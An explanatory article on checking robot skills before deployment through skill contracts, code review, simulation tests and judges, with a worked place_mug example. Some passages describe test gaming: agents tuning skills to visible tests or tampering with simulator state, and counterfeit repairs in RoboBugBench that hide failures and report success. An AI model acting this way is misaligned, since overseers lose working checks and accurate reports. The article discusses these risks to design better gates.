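# Code Review and Simulation Testing of New Robot Skills Before Deployment

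## Robot skills and the checks they pass before use

A robot skill is a named, reusable piece of behaviour, such as grasping a cup or climbing a step, that a robot's planning software can call. Engineers write skills by hand or train them from data, and since 2022 language models have written them too. A faulty skill on a physical robot can damage the machine or its surroundings, or injure someone nearby, so developers have good reason to check a new one before it runs. Two kinds of check need no physical robot. In code review, a person or a program reads the skill's code and looks for mistakes. In simulation testing, the skill runs on a simulated robot, where mistakes cause no physical harm. Either check can serve as a gate, which keeps any skill that fails it out of the set the robot may use.

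### Skills, primitives and planners

Skill code calls primitives, the basic functions that a robot's software offers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, divides primitives into perception (find an object in the camera image, estimate its position and orientation), planning (choose a grasp, work out the joint angles that bring the hand there) and control (move to a pose, close the gripper). A skill puts these calls in order. For example, a hypothetical skill called place_mug makes an arm move a mug from a tray to a shelf. Its code locates the mug, chooses a grasp on the handle, lifts the mug, moves it over the shelf, lowers it and lets go. The code may hand some of these steps to a learned policy, a neural network that maps sensor readings to robot actions and has no readable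 program logic.

The admitted skills form the skill library, from which a planner or a language model chooses. SayCan (2022) chose one skill at a time. A language model scored each skill's written description against the instruction, a learned value function estimated whether the skill could succeed from the robot's current state, and the robot ran the skill with the highest combined score. In some other systems, the model issues a structured call, such as place_mug with a shelf height, and waits for the result before picking the next call. In others, it writes a short program that calls several skills and includes loops and conditions.

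In all three arrangements, the caller uses the skill without verifying it. A planner that calls place_mug relies on the skill's name, its description and a few parameters, and a defect inside the skill affects every task that uses it.

### How language models came to write skills

A list of skill choices handles quantities, loops and geometry poorly. Code as Policies (Liang et al., 2022) instead gave a language model a few worked examples and had it write Python that queried perception functions, did geometric arithmetic and called control primitives. Li and colleagues report that on long tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the generated programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that worked in natural language. That planner could not express the spatial tasks at all.

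The more important change for checking was that a program remains available after the run that produced it. Reviewers can read it, edit it, compare it with an earlier version, and rerun it in simulation with a different seed, the number that sets the random starting conditions.

A new skill can also go into a library for later use. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stored each program it wrote once the language model GPT-4, acting as a critic, had judged it successful, and reused the stored programs in later tasks. A wrongly admitted skill in Minecraft wastes some game time. Lifelong Robot Library Learning (2024) built up a similar library for robots, where mistakes are more serious.

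In 2026 researchers applied general-purpose coding agents to robots. These agents were developed for work on software repositories, where they edit files, run tests and try again, and they follow much the same routine with robots. RHO and OpenRUA run the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex against simulated robots. ASPIRE works mainly in simulation but also transfers its skills to real robots. Li and colleagues illustrate the loop with a composite example in which an agent compares images from just before and after a failed grasp and sees that the fingers closed on nothing. It finds that its code aimed at the middle of the pot instead of the handle. It then corrects the target, reruns the program from fifty starting states and writes a note on the repair for other agents to use.

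ASPIRE's execution engine records each perception and control call, shows the agent images from before and after it, and reruns candidate repairs. This feedback seems to matter a great deal. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of perturbed manipulation tasks, the engine and a skill library together raised ASPIRE's average success from 14% to 62%, and an evolutionary search over programs added another 10 percentage points.

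Unlike most code repositories, a robot task comes with no tests that encode what the program should do. Somebody has to build the judge, the survey's term for whatever decides whether a run succeeded.

### OpenGo, a library with two gates

*OpenGo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of Science and Technology of China that runs a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, through the agent framework OpenClaw. Users type instructions into Feishu, a messaging platform. A language model, which the team calls the dispatcher, turns each instruction into a sequence of pairs (k₁, θ₁), (k₂, θ₂) and so on, where each k is a skill from the library and each θ is its set of parameter values.

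A language model that controls a robot freely makes mistakes such as invalid skill calls, unsafe parameter values and behaviour that does not account for the robot's body or the scene. To contain these mistakes, the team allowed the dispatcher only to select skills and set their parameters within fixed bounds. Every skill follows a template with five fields. The right-hand column below shows illustrative values for place_mug.

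| Field | Content in OpenGo | place_mug (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill head | Identifier and a label for its meaning | place_mug, "put a mug on a shelf" |
| Parameters | Adjustable values such as distance, speed, duration or turning angle | Shelf height 0.8 to 1.4 m; arm speed 0.1 to 0.4 m/s |
| Constraints | Preconditions and safety boundaries, such as terrain, valid robot states, actuator limits and forbidden transitions | Gripper empty; mug upright on the tray |
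| Function | The code itself, which stays fixed after validation | Locate, grasp, lift, move, lower, release |
| Prompts | Text that helps the dispatcher decide when and how to use the skill | "Use when someone asks to put a mug away" |

The safety argument rests mostly on keeping the function separate from the parameters. The dispatcher can request a slower walk or a wider turn but cannot rewrite the code that moves the legs. Before giving the model the list of skills, OpenGo removes those whose constraints the current scene violates. A separate module checks that the robot is in a valid state for the next step, and an emergency stop triggers if the robot enters a dangerous state.

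A language model also generates new skills, as candidate basic units of action. Each candidate goes through code review and then simulation. Code review checks whether the skill's interface fits the system that will call it, and also covers the parameter definitions and safety assumptions. Simulation tests whether the skill executes, remains stable and stays within the robot's control limits. A candidate that passes both checks enters the library, and the dispatcher can call it on the real Go2. The team's demonstrations include walking forward, turning around, a backflip and a dance. The team plans to add obstacle avoidance and navigation later.

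The paper gives very little evidence that code review and simulation testing work, because its experiments measure latency. Li and colleagues ran each action ten times on the Go2 and timed the delay between the instruction and the first movement, then did the same for combinations of two to four instructions, five times each. The first call to a skill took longer than later ones, and skills with more parameters took longer to start. The skills that ran on the robot had passed both checks, but the team doesn't report how many candidates either check rejected or what defects were found, so readers can't tell how many bad skills the checks would stop. The team also doesn't say whether a person, a language model or some other tool reviews the code, or which simulator they used.

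OpenGo adjusts the default parameter values of its skills over time, within their permitted ranges, in response to successful and failed runs and user comments. The function itself does not change after validation, but the robot may end up using a combination of values that was never simulated. In the illustrative place_mug, a pass at 0.2 m/s with a low shelf is little evidence that the skill would pass at 0.4 m/s with a high one. The paper also does not report how much of each range the simulation covered.

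### Skills from app stores

In OpenGo, one team controls both the supply of candidate skills and the checks they must pass before use. An app store separates these roles, since a stranger may write a skill that the robot's owner then installs.

OpenMind, a robotics software company, opened an app store for humanoid and four-legged robots in January 2026. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that at launch the store supported robots from ten manufacturers and held five apps, all made by OpenMind, and that outside developers could begin publishing their own. The apps run on the company's operating system, OM1. According to the *OM1* documentation, the system assumes that the manufacturer's software already provides primitives, which are elementary commands such as "run", "smile" or moving a given number of metres. Developers can try an agent in the simulators Gazebo and Isaac Sim, where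 OM1 supports two Unitree models. The documentation presents simulation as a convenience for prototyping and does not require it before publication.

Unitree, the maker of the Go2, began a public beta of its own robot app store in December 2025 and opened it fully, as UniStore, on 7 May 2026. etnet's *【ＡＩ】宇樹UniStore正式全面開放，為全球首個人形機器人任務動作應用商店* (2026) reported the company's promise that developing and downloading robot apps would be as simple as using apps on a phone. Accounts differ on which robots the store supported at launch. According to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026), it worked with one humanoid, the G1, and offered actions such as dancing, boxing and striding. Rambler's *Unitree открыла маркетплейс навыков для гуманоидов и робособак*, citing the trade outlet Pandaily, reports 24 actions, support for a second humanoid and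 two robot dogs, and that outside developers may publish.

A search found no statement from OpenMind or Unitree on how they vet skills submitted by outsiders, so their procedures remain unclear. The closest thing from OpenMind is a remark by its chief executive, Jan Liphardt, to SiliconANGLE (2025) that robots should be easy for humans to "understand, guardrail, and improve", which states a goal but doesn't commit the company to any procedure. RoboStore's *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*, a reseller's account of the beta, describes a developer manual with instructions for packaging, uploading and submitting an action. The article mentions no review step, though the manual may well contain one. The only condition that CnTechPost reports is a minimum system version, which does little more than guard against incompatibility.

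The volume of submissions could make checks before use more pressing. Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026) reported about 200 apps for Reachy Mini, a robot from the AI company Hugging Face, when the company's store formally launched. The chief executive said he had built one of them, an office receptionist, in under two hours. Much of what the stores offer so far is entertainment, but OpenMind's catalogue already includes elderly care and home security, according to the Ukrainian agency UNIAN, and Liphardt expects floor washing and help with laundry to follow.

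### What a reviewer can read

Some submissions would be hard to review even for a store that wanted to review them all. The actions that users share on Unitree's platform include trained models, according to EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025). A trained model contains very little code for a reviewer to read.

Suppose the skill place_mug exists in two versions, and both drop the mug because they open the gripper too high above the shelf, say at 5 cm. The first version is written as code, so a reviewer can find the line that sets the release height and correct it. The second is a policy learned from demonstrations of the same task. Its release height depends on the network's weights, so a reviewer has no such line to check. Because one good rollout (a single execution from start to end) shows only that the policy worked once, the practical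 way to discover the fault is to run the policy from many starting positions and watch where it releases the mug.

Many skills combine code with a learned policy. The code determines when the policy runs, for how long, and what happens if it fails. A reviewer can read this code but cannot read the policy inside the skill, so checking the skill relies more on simulation. The results are therefore subject to any doubts about the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a skill's behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot.

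Readable code can still fail. The survey by Li and colleagues cites ViLaIn, a system whose language model writes planning problems in a formal notation. At least 99% of its output was syntactically correct, but in the hardest test domain only 58% of the problems led to a plan that a symbolic validator accepted, before any robot moved. The benchmark CodeActionBench checks separately whether a commanded motion finished and whether the task succeeded, because an arm can complete its movement and still leave the mug on the tray.

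### False acceptance and false rejection

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance, in which the gate passes a defective skill or counts a failed run as a success, puts a defect on the robot. A false rejection, in which it rejects a sound skill, wastes work, and if this happens often, developers will be tempted to loosen the gate or bypass it.

How many defective skills end up in the library depends on the candidates as well as on the gate. Write d for the share of candidates that are defective, a for the share of defective ones that the gate passes and r for the share of sound ones that it rejects. The defective share of the library is then

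d·a / (d·a + (1 − d)(1 − r)).

For example, a gate might admit 10% of defective skills (a = 10%) and reject 5% of sound ones (r = 5%). If 20 of 100 candidates are defective, it admits 2 defective skills and 76 sound ones, so under 3% of the library is defective. If 60 of the 100 are defective, as might happen when a model generates candidates in bulk, the same gate admits 6 defective skills and 38 sound ones, and the defective share rises to about 14%.

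How much a second gate helps depends on whether both gates miss the same defects. Suppose code review passes 40% of defective skills and simulation passes 25% (again, illustrative figures). If their misses are independent, 10% of defective skills get through both. But if the reviewer and the simulator both use the same wrong weight for the mug, their misses overlap, and as many as 25% can get through. Sound skills must also pass both gates, so false rejections add up.

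Repair loops, in which an agent keeps revising and resubmitting a skill, also raise the chance that a defective version will pass. If the checks wrongly accept 10% of defective versions and the tries are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten defective versions will pass.

Real judges can have considerable error rates. Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen detectors built on vision-language models (models that take images and text) reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on FailBench, a test of how well automatic detectors recognise failed manipulation. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5 and the best detector's two error rates average 23%.

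Judges that read the simulator's state directly avoid that kind of mistake, but they can still apply the wrong test. OpenRUA's developers reviewed their agent's failed episodes and found that about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction never mentioned or that contradicted the instruction. In some of those episodes, the robot may have followed the instruction exactly.

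## Setting the acceptance criteria

An instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf" doesn't specify how far from the edge the mug must be, how hard the arm may press, or what the robot should do if the grasp fails. A skill contract specifies these details in advance.

The contract lists the skill's preconditions, parameter ranges, success condition, safety limits and abort behaviour. Developers should write it before they run any check, because someone who has already watched the skill run will be tempted to define success as whatever it did. Li and colleagues describe RAPID, a system that writes robot code from a single human demonstration. It infers a success test for each phase of the demonstration before it writes the code for that phase.

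### A contract for place_mug

The contract below keeps the shelf heights and arm speeds from the OpenGo-style template. It adds a success condition, a timeout and an abort clause, which have no separate fields in that template. It assumes a mug with a base 8 cm across and a shelf 25 cm deep.

| Clause | place_mug (all values illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Frames | Base frame: origin on the floor below the arm, x forwards, y to the left, z upwards. Shelf frame: origin at the front left corner of the shelf surface, x along the front edge, y towards the wall, z upwards |
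| Preconditions | Gripper empty; one empty mug upright on the tray; a free patch of shelf at least 15 cm by 15 cm; success condition not yet true |
| Parameters | Shelf height 0.8 to 1.4 m (z in the base frame); arm speed 0.1 to 0.4 m/s |
| Success condition | For 1 s without a break: the mug's whole base rests on the shelf, at least 2 cm behind the front edge; the mug leans less than 5°; the gripper exerts no force on it |
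| Speed and force | Gripper speed at most 0.4 m/s, and at most 0.1 m/s within 10 cm of the shelf; contact force at most 20 N |
| Workspace | Gripper within x 0.2 to 0.9 m, y −0.6 to 0.6 m, z 0.4 to 1.7 m (base frame) |
| Handling | Mug tilts at most 15° while the arm carries it; no other object moves more than 5 mm |
| Timeout | 45 s from the call |
| Abort | Before the grasp: stop, open the gripper, retreat. With the mug in the gripper: stop, keep hold, return the mug to the tray if the path is clear, otherwise stay still and call an operator. After release: retreat without touching the mug and report failure |

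Every length needs a unit and a frame, meaning the origin and axes used to measure it. Suppose the tray stands 0.5 m above the floor, and the planner measures shelf heights from the tray while the skill measures them from the floor. For a shelf 1.4 m above the floor, the planner sends 0.9 m. A range check accepts this value, and the arm aims half a metre too low.

The clauses also have to be consistent with each other. At the lowest permitted speed, moving along a 1.5 m path takes 15 s, not counting time for looking or grasping, so a 15 s timeout would fail sound runs. The last precondition is needed even though it looks redundant. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found that it was missing from a transport task in the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa. The source and destination counters could be the same, in which case the task counted as done before the robot moved.

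The right abort behaviour depends on the phase. Opening the gripper is harmless before the grasp but drops the mug afterwards. A contract that specifies only "stop on error" leaves that choice to whoever writes the code.

Software can enforce some clauses directly. Li and colleagues describe interface contracts, which restrict a generated program to the skills and operators a robot offers, and safety contracts, which use a solver to check that commands meet required conditions. The success condition is harder to enforce because somebody has to decide what counts as evidence that the mug is on the shelf.

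### How a mug on the edge passes

Suppose the simulation counts a run as a success once the mug's centre is above the shelf and its base is within 1 cm of the surface. A mug whose centre is 1 cm behind the front edge meets both conditions, although 3 cm of its base hangs over the edge. The mug stands because its centre of mass is above the shelf. If its centre of mass is 5 cm above the base, the mug topples once it tilts towards the edge by arctan(1/5), about 11°. With its whole base on the shelf, it would have to tilt by arctan(4/5), about 39°. These conditions also accept a mug that the fingers still hold just above the shelf.

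Published benchmarks contain similar faults. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SimAudit, a language-model pipeline that looks for disagreements between a task's instruction and the code that checks whether the robot completed it. An agent reads both, predicts a state that the code will misclassify, and builds that state in the simulator. In one task, the robot had to place an object on a stand. The code tested only whether the object was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the grippers had received the command to open. SimAudit had the robot carry a computer mouse over the stand, then sent the open command. The benchmark recorded a success although the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

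Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, the audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty were false acceptances and 21 were false rejections. In 17 cases the judge's code omitted a condition that the instruction required. In 16 it relied on an indirect signal such as the gripper command, and in 10 it defined the target region too broadly, so that a straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as inside the cup. In three it returned a result too early, for instance while a stack of blocks was toppling. In the remaining 15 it added a requirement that the instruction did not mention.

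The pipeline searched for awkward states, so these counts don't give the error rate on ordinary runs. To estimate that, Song and colleagues repaired the judges and scored the same rollouts of released policies with both versions. The verdict changed on at most 9.1% of any policy's rollouts, and the policies kept their rank order. Scores on single tasks changed much more. On a bell-ringing task, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it. The single-task figure matters more for a skill library because the gate judges one skill at a time, so accurate judges for other skills don't make up for a bad judge for place_mug.

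The contract's success condition uses three of their repairs. It tests the force between the gripper and the mug instead of the command to open, includes the edge margin the loose version lacked, and requires the conditions to hold for one second.

Some tasks also need a condition on how the robot reached the end state. Chen and colleagues audited seven simulation benchmarks and reported 22 bugs and four design limitations, including permissive success checks. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A policy sped up by approximating its computation instead knocked the bottle off the table and into the target region, and the benchmark counted this as a success. When the team required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, this policy's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's rate stayed at 24%. The handling limits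 in place_mug should rule out similar successes, since an arm that bats the mug onto the shelf will probably tilt it past 15°.

Thresholds also need a reason. In a scanning task, Chen and colleagues varied how far the object could be out of line with the scanner. The original policy scored lower than an accelerated one at a tolerance of 25 mm (31% against 36%) but higher at 50 mm (58% against 50%). A developer who sets the mug's edge margin at 2 cm should be able to explain the figure, perhaps by how far a mug moves when a neighbouring object nudges it. The developer should also check whether the skill's pass or fail result changes at 1 cm or 3 cm.

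Tightening every condition would cause sound skills to be rejected. In another audited task, the instruction was to put a shoe on a mat, but the code also required the toe to point a particular way. Accepting both directions raised the original policy's success rate from 65% to 74%. A place_mug test that required the handle to point right would make the same mistake, unless the household cares which way the handle points and the contract includes that preference.

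Nobody would guess the 2 cm margin from "put the mug on the shelf", so whoever writes place_mug should be told about it. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes failures that occurred when an agent was not given such requirements. It sorted 413 failed episodes by the stage at which the decisive error occurred, and put 238 of them (58%) into classes that cover task criteria and undocumented behaviour of the machine. In some of these, the agent completed the task as it understood the instruction but missed a numerical threshold or a region that the benchmark required. Others had nothing to do with criteria, such as a freezer door that closed while the agent fetched a tray, so unstated or contradictory criteria account for a smaller share, the quarter already mentioned.

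### Choosing a judge

Even a precise success condition needs a judge that can observe whether it has been met. Possible judges use different evidence and are prone to different mistakes.

| Judge | Evidence | A mistake it could make on place_mug |
|---|---|---|
| Test on simulator state | Exact positions, contacts and forces | Accepts an overhanging mug because the test omits the edge |
| Check written by a model | Whatever signals the model selects | Repeats a misreading that is also in the skill |
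| Vision-language model | Camera images and the instruction | Overlooks that the fingers still hold the mug |
| Formal check | A plan or recorded run, compared with a logical formula | Confirms a formula that describes the wrong shelf |
| Person | The scene or a video | Misses a brief, hard knock against the shelf |

Tests that read simulator state cannot run on a physical robot, because no program can look up the mug's exact position. Developers often use vision-language models there instead.

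*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen such detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, most of them on real robots. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Its scores on individual sources with both successes and failures ranged from 0.60 to 0.90, so an error rate measured on someone else's videos is a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a new robot and camera. The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

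Accuracy depended mainly on what the detector had to see. Detectors did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on small parts making contact, none exceeded an accuracy of 0.60, which is little better than guessing. Much of place_mug's success condition concerns contact, including whether the base rests on the shelf and whether the fingers have let go. A vision-language model could probably tell a mug on the floor from a mug on the shelf, but a force or finger-position sensor would be a better way to check the release.

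When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success, which in a gate leads to false acceptances. Navasardyan and colleagues established the mechanism behind this on one model and assumed it for the others. Two of the specialised detectors erred the other way, answering "failure" to almost everything. Two remedies brought small gains. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised the best detector's score by 2.3 percentage points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. The panel did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which may be more accurate.

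Human judgment is still the usual reference, although people's error rate is rarely measured. In the SimAudit study, two annotators confirmed all 61 defects. But Song and colleagues had counted only defects that were clear in the pictures, so this agreement is little evidence of how well people judge borderline cases, such as a mug 1.9 cm from the edge. For those cases, a person needs a ruler or a simulator readout as much as an automatic judge does.

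### Separate authors and hidden tests

A language model that writes place_mug can also write its test, which is quick but risky. Suppose the model assumes that y runs from the wall to the front edge, when it actually runs the other way. To place the mug near the wall, the model sets the target to y = 5 cm. The mug lands with its centre 5 cm from the front edge, leaving 1 cm between its base and the edge, half the required margin. The test reverses the axis too, so it calculates that the mug is 20 cm from the front edge and passes. Running more seeds doesn't reveal the mistake, because the test reverses the axis in every rollout.

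A search found no study of how often this happens with robot skills, but simulation benchmarks offer a close parallel. RoboTwin, the benchmark with the shoe task, keeps a test scene only if a scripted expert passes the judge there. In the shoe task, the expert demonstrations used the same unstated toe direction that the judge favored, so the expert's success could not reveal the hidden requirement.

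In SimAudit, an agent first uses only the instruction to describe what must be true when the task is done, then uses only the code to describe what the judge accepts. A second model, which did not write the test and never sees the code, decides from rendered images whether the claimed defect is real. This reviewer rejected about two-thirds of the 183 suspected defects that the agent's own tests had confirmed. Annotators examined 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects.

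Having different authors write the skill and its tests helps only as far as they read the task differently. Two language models may well interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way, especially if they come from the same developer. A test author who works from the contract and never sees the skill's code has less opportunity to copy its assumptions. A person could catch the reversed axis by looking at a rendered image of the final scene, where the mug would be visibly at the front of the shelf.

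Hidden tests deal with a different problem. An author who can see the test can tune the skill to it, and this risk grows when an agent revises a skill many times. Li and colleagues give two examples of limiting an agent's access to the test. In CodeActionBench, the agent never learns how its run was scored. EmbodiedSWE keeps grading apart from the environment the agent works in, so the agent can't tamper with the simulator's state.

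Hiding the requirement itself would repeat the problem in OpenRUA, where the agent missed thresholds it had no way of knowing. For place_mug, it is sensible to publish the whole contract, including the 2 cm margin, and hide only the particular mugs, tray positions, shelf heights and seeds used in the final test. A hidden test can still be wrong, and a mistake such as a reversed axis is harder to notice when the test is hidden.

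### Counterfeit repairs in RoboBugBench

One way to test acceptance criteria is to submit bad work on purpose and see what passes. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) did this with a benchmark of 33 real defects in Nav2, a navigation system for mobile robots. A language model receives the faulty source files and a description of how the robot failed, and returns a repair. The benchmark compiles the repair and drives a simulated robot through a mission. Some criteria cover behaviour that the faulty version got wrong. Because a robot that never moves would satisfy a rule against collisions, other criteria check that behaviour that already worked still does.

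Tuzikov wrote fake repairs for 11 of the defects. Each suppressed the visible failure without fixing its cause, for example by ignoring the setting that triggered a crash. The acceptance rule shipped with the benchmark passed all 11. It also passed five correct repairs, so testing it only on those would have made it look well calibrated.

The shipped rule checks separately whether each run's measurements fall inside a band fitted to runs of the correct version. The distributional alternative compares all of a candidate's runs with all the reference runs. For each measured quantity, it applies a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It also corrects for testing many quantities at once. In place_mug, for example, the reference skill might release the mug anywhere from 0 to 3 cm above the shelf. A candidate that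 always releases it at 2.8 cm stays inside the band, but its runs as a group differ plainly from the reference runs.

A significance level α sets how strong the evidence of a difference must be before the rule rejects a repair. A higher α makes rejection easier.

| Decision rule | Counterfeits rejected (of 11) | Correct repairs rejected (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped rule, run by run | 0 | 0 |
| Distributional, α = 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
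| Distributional, α = 0.01 | 4 | 0 |
| Distributional, α = 0.05 | 7 | 1 |

The middle setting seems to improve the test without causing false rejections, but the evidence that it causes none is thin. Zero rejections among five correct repairs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-rejection rate as high as 45%. The test also penalises any difference from the reference, so it could reject a skill that handles the mug more gently. A person should look at what changed before treating such a rejection as final.

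At least four counterfeits passed every rule, and Tuzikov's explanation applies to any skill. The judge records only part of the system's state. If a counterfeit and a correct repair produce the same records, no rule based on those records can distinguish them, however many runs it uses. In one case, the program divided by zero when the setting that controls how often the robot refreshes its position estimate was set to zero. The counterfeit accepted new values for the setting, reported success and stored them in a variable that nothing else read. The robot then drove just as it would have with the correct repair.

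Setting the acceptance criteria includes choosing what the tests record. For example, a version of the place_mug skill could ignore its arm-speed parameter and always move at 0.2 m/s. Tests that record only where the mug ends up would miss this fault. If the contract also requires a log of the speed limit in force and the speed the arm reached, one run with the limit set to 0.1 m/s would expose it.

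The result of 11 out of 11 is not an estimate of how often bad repairs get through in practice, because Tuzikov knew both the defects and the criteria, unlike an ordinary repair writer. Three language models, given one attempt each, had between 24% and 36% of their repairs accepted. None of the accepted repairs broke behaviour that the criteria protected, although some may have been ineffective in ways the benchmark could not detect. All the tests were in simulation and none involved an arm, so it is unknown how well the figures apply to manipulation skills.

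### Success without safety

A skill can meet its success condition and still do damage along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It keeps the tasks and success tests of two simulation benchmarks unchanged and adds limits on contact force, disturbance of nearby objects, tilt and slip of the held object, joint torque, and the arm's collisions with itself.

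Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their rollouts on the tabletop benchmark but broke at least one limit in 18–28% of all rollouts. Most of the unsafe rollouts succeeded, and these unsafe successes made up 17–24% of all rollouts. On the kitchen benchmark, 38–56% of successful rollouts were unsafe. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which used different scenes and its own measure of safety, found that 12.5–37.5% of successful episodes were unsafe across four policies.

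Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. Among five kitchen policies tested on the same starting conditions, the success rate rose from 43% to 82% while the share of safe rollouts stayed between 49% and 52%. An acceptance test that counted only successes would have ranked the 82% policy well above the others without checking how it moved.

The exact percentages depend on where Fan and colleagues set the limits, which they describe as simulator proxies that don't certify anything about real hardware. The simulator also smooths out short impacts. In a small trial on a physical arm, judged from video and covering only two kinds of limit, 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe, so the effect isn't purely an artefact of simulation.

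The place_mug contract takes two of its limits from this work, 5 mm for the movement of other objects and 15° for tilt. It does not use the 200 N force limit, which comes from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. An empty 350 g mug weighs about 3.4 N, so an arm setting it down would be pressing far too hard well before it reached 200 N.

If the contact force limit is 200 N, a pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a contact of 201 N as for one of 500 N. Fan and colleagues therefore also score severity by dividing the excess over the limit by a fixed scale and capping the result at 1. With a scale of 200 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 400 N or more scores 1. Developers can use this score to decide which violations to investigate first, while still rejecting a skill for any violation.

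The judge has to monitor the whole run to catch these violations. On the tabletop benchmark, the force typically exceeded its limit for only a single step of the robot's control loop, so a test of the final scene would miss it. A displaced object usually stayed displaced, so a later check would still detect it.

Some limits may be impossible to meet. In a task that moved objects from a counter to a cabinet, the policy with the lowest rate of violations still broke a limit in 77% of its successful rollouts. This might mean that all the policies were poor at avoiding contact, or that the task is nearly impossible without it. Before any candidate skill arrives, developers can test whether a limit is achievable by having an experienced operator guide the simulated arm through place_mug. If the operator can't stay under 20 N, the limit or the shelf layout needs to change before testing begins,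 because relaxing the limit after a favoured skill has failed would defeat its purpose.

The same limits should apply to failed runs. Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed runs broke at least one limit, compared with 22% of successful ones. The tests for place_mug should therefore include runs that are meant to fail, such as one where the mug slips during the lift or something blocks the shelf, and check that the arm stays within its limits while it aborts.

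## Reviewing the skill's code

A written contract gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. Code review is a form of static testing, which examines software without running it, so it can cover lines that test runs rarely reach, such as those that handle a stalled arm. Evidence on how well code review works for robots is scattered. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on testing robots but covers only dynamic testing, in which the software runs.

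Automatic checks should run before human review because they take almost no effort. A reviewer who has to point out a missing import has less attention left for checking where a coordinate came from.

### Five faults in place_mug

The version of place_mug below has five planted faults. Its primitives and numbers are illustrative. `move_to` takes metres and radians in the base frame, and `grasp` returns False if the fingers close on nothing. The listing omits the abort behaviour and the final report to the planner for brevity.

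```python
 1  def place_mug(arm, camera, shelf_height, arm_speed):
 2      mug = camera.find("mug")
 3      arm.move_to(mug.above(0.10), speed=arm_speed)
 4      arm.grasp(mug.handle)
 5      arm.move_to(mug.above(0.30), speed=arm_speed)
 6
 7      spot = Pose(x=0.30, y=0.12, z=shelf_height + 0.15, yaw=90)
 8      arm.move_to(spot, speed=arm_speed)
 9
10      while arm.hand_height() > shelf_height + 0.05:
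11          arm.step_down(0.005)
12
13      arm.open_gripper()
14      arm.retreat(0.15)
```

Line 4 does not check the result of the grasp. If the fingers miss the handle, the arm still moves to the shelf and goes through the whole placing motion with nothing in the gripper.

Line 7 has two faults. Its x and y values are shelf coordinates, 30 cm along the front edge and 12 cm behind it. `move_to` treats them as base coordinates, which puts the target 30 cm in front of the arm and 12 cm to its left. That point is inside the permitted workspace, so a range check accepts it, and the arm may release the mug well short of the shelf. The second fault is the yaw value of 90, which is meant as degrees but read as radians. 90 radians is fourteen full turns plus 117°, so a controller that discards full turns would leave the hand 27° off. The contract doesn't specify which way the handle points, so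 a test of the final scene might never reveal this fault.

The loop on lines 10 and 11 has no time limit. If the arm stalls, the hand stops descending and the loop never ends, although the contract allows only 45 s.

Line 13 opens the gripper once the hand is 5 cm above the shelf, which assumes that the fingers hold the mug exactly 5 cm above its base. If they hold it at 3 cm, the mug drops 2 cm. If they hold it at 7 cm, the mug touches the shelf early and the arm keeps pushing down. The arm may then stall, and it would stay stalled because there is no time limit.

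### What tools can check

The review starts with a compiler or type checker, which catches many faults, though it would find none of the five. Much open-source robot software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. ROS projects consist of many packages that depend on each other, and a package may fail because its list of dependencies is incomplete. *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020) estimates that such dependency bugs make up to 15% of all reported ROS bugs. It finds that lightweight tools can detect them efficiently, although a general tool is difficult to build.

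A tool then parses the skill's code and compares every call with the list of primitives that a skill may use. It can also check the number, type and range of the arguments. If the list allows yaw values only between −2π and 2π, the tool rejects the 90 on line 7.

The same tool can enforce rules about order and structure. One rule might require every skill to use the result of `grasp`, and another might require a deadline in every loop that moves the arm. These rules would catch the faults on lines 4 and 10. A third could forbid `open_gripper` with a mug in the hand until a contact test has passed, which would catch the fault on line 13. Someone has to think of each rule, usually after a person has found that kind of fault once. Strict rules also flag sound code, such as a loop that has no deadline but always ends after ten steps.

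Unit checkers look for mistakes such as adding metres to seconds. They store each unit as a list of exponents, so a speed in m/s has exponent 1 for metres and −1 for seconds. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents. Adding, comparing or assigning them is valid only if their exponents match. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* describes a tool that takes units from shared libraries and follows them through a program. It found inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source systems, and 87% of its high-confidence reports were correct. Kate, Ore and colleagues point out in *Phys* (2018) that earlier tools either required developers to annotate their variables or covered only variables connected to well-known robotics libraries.

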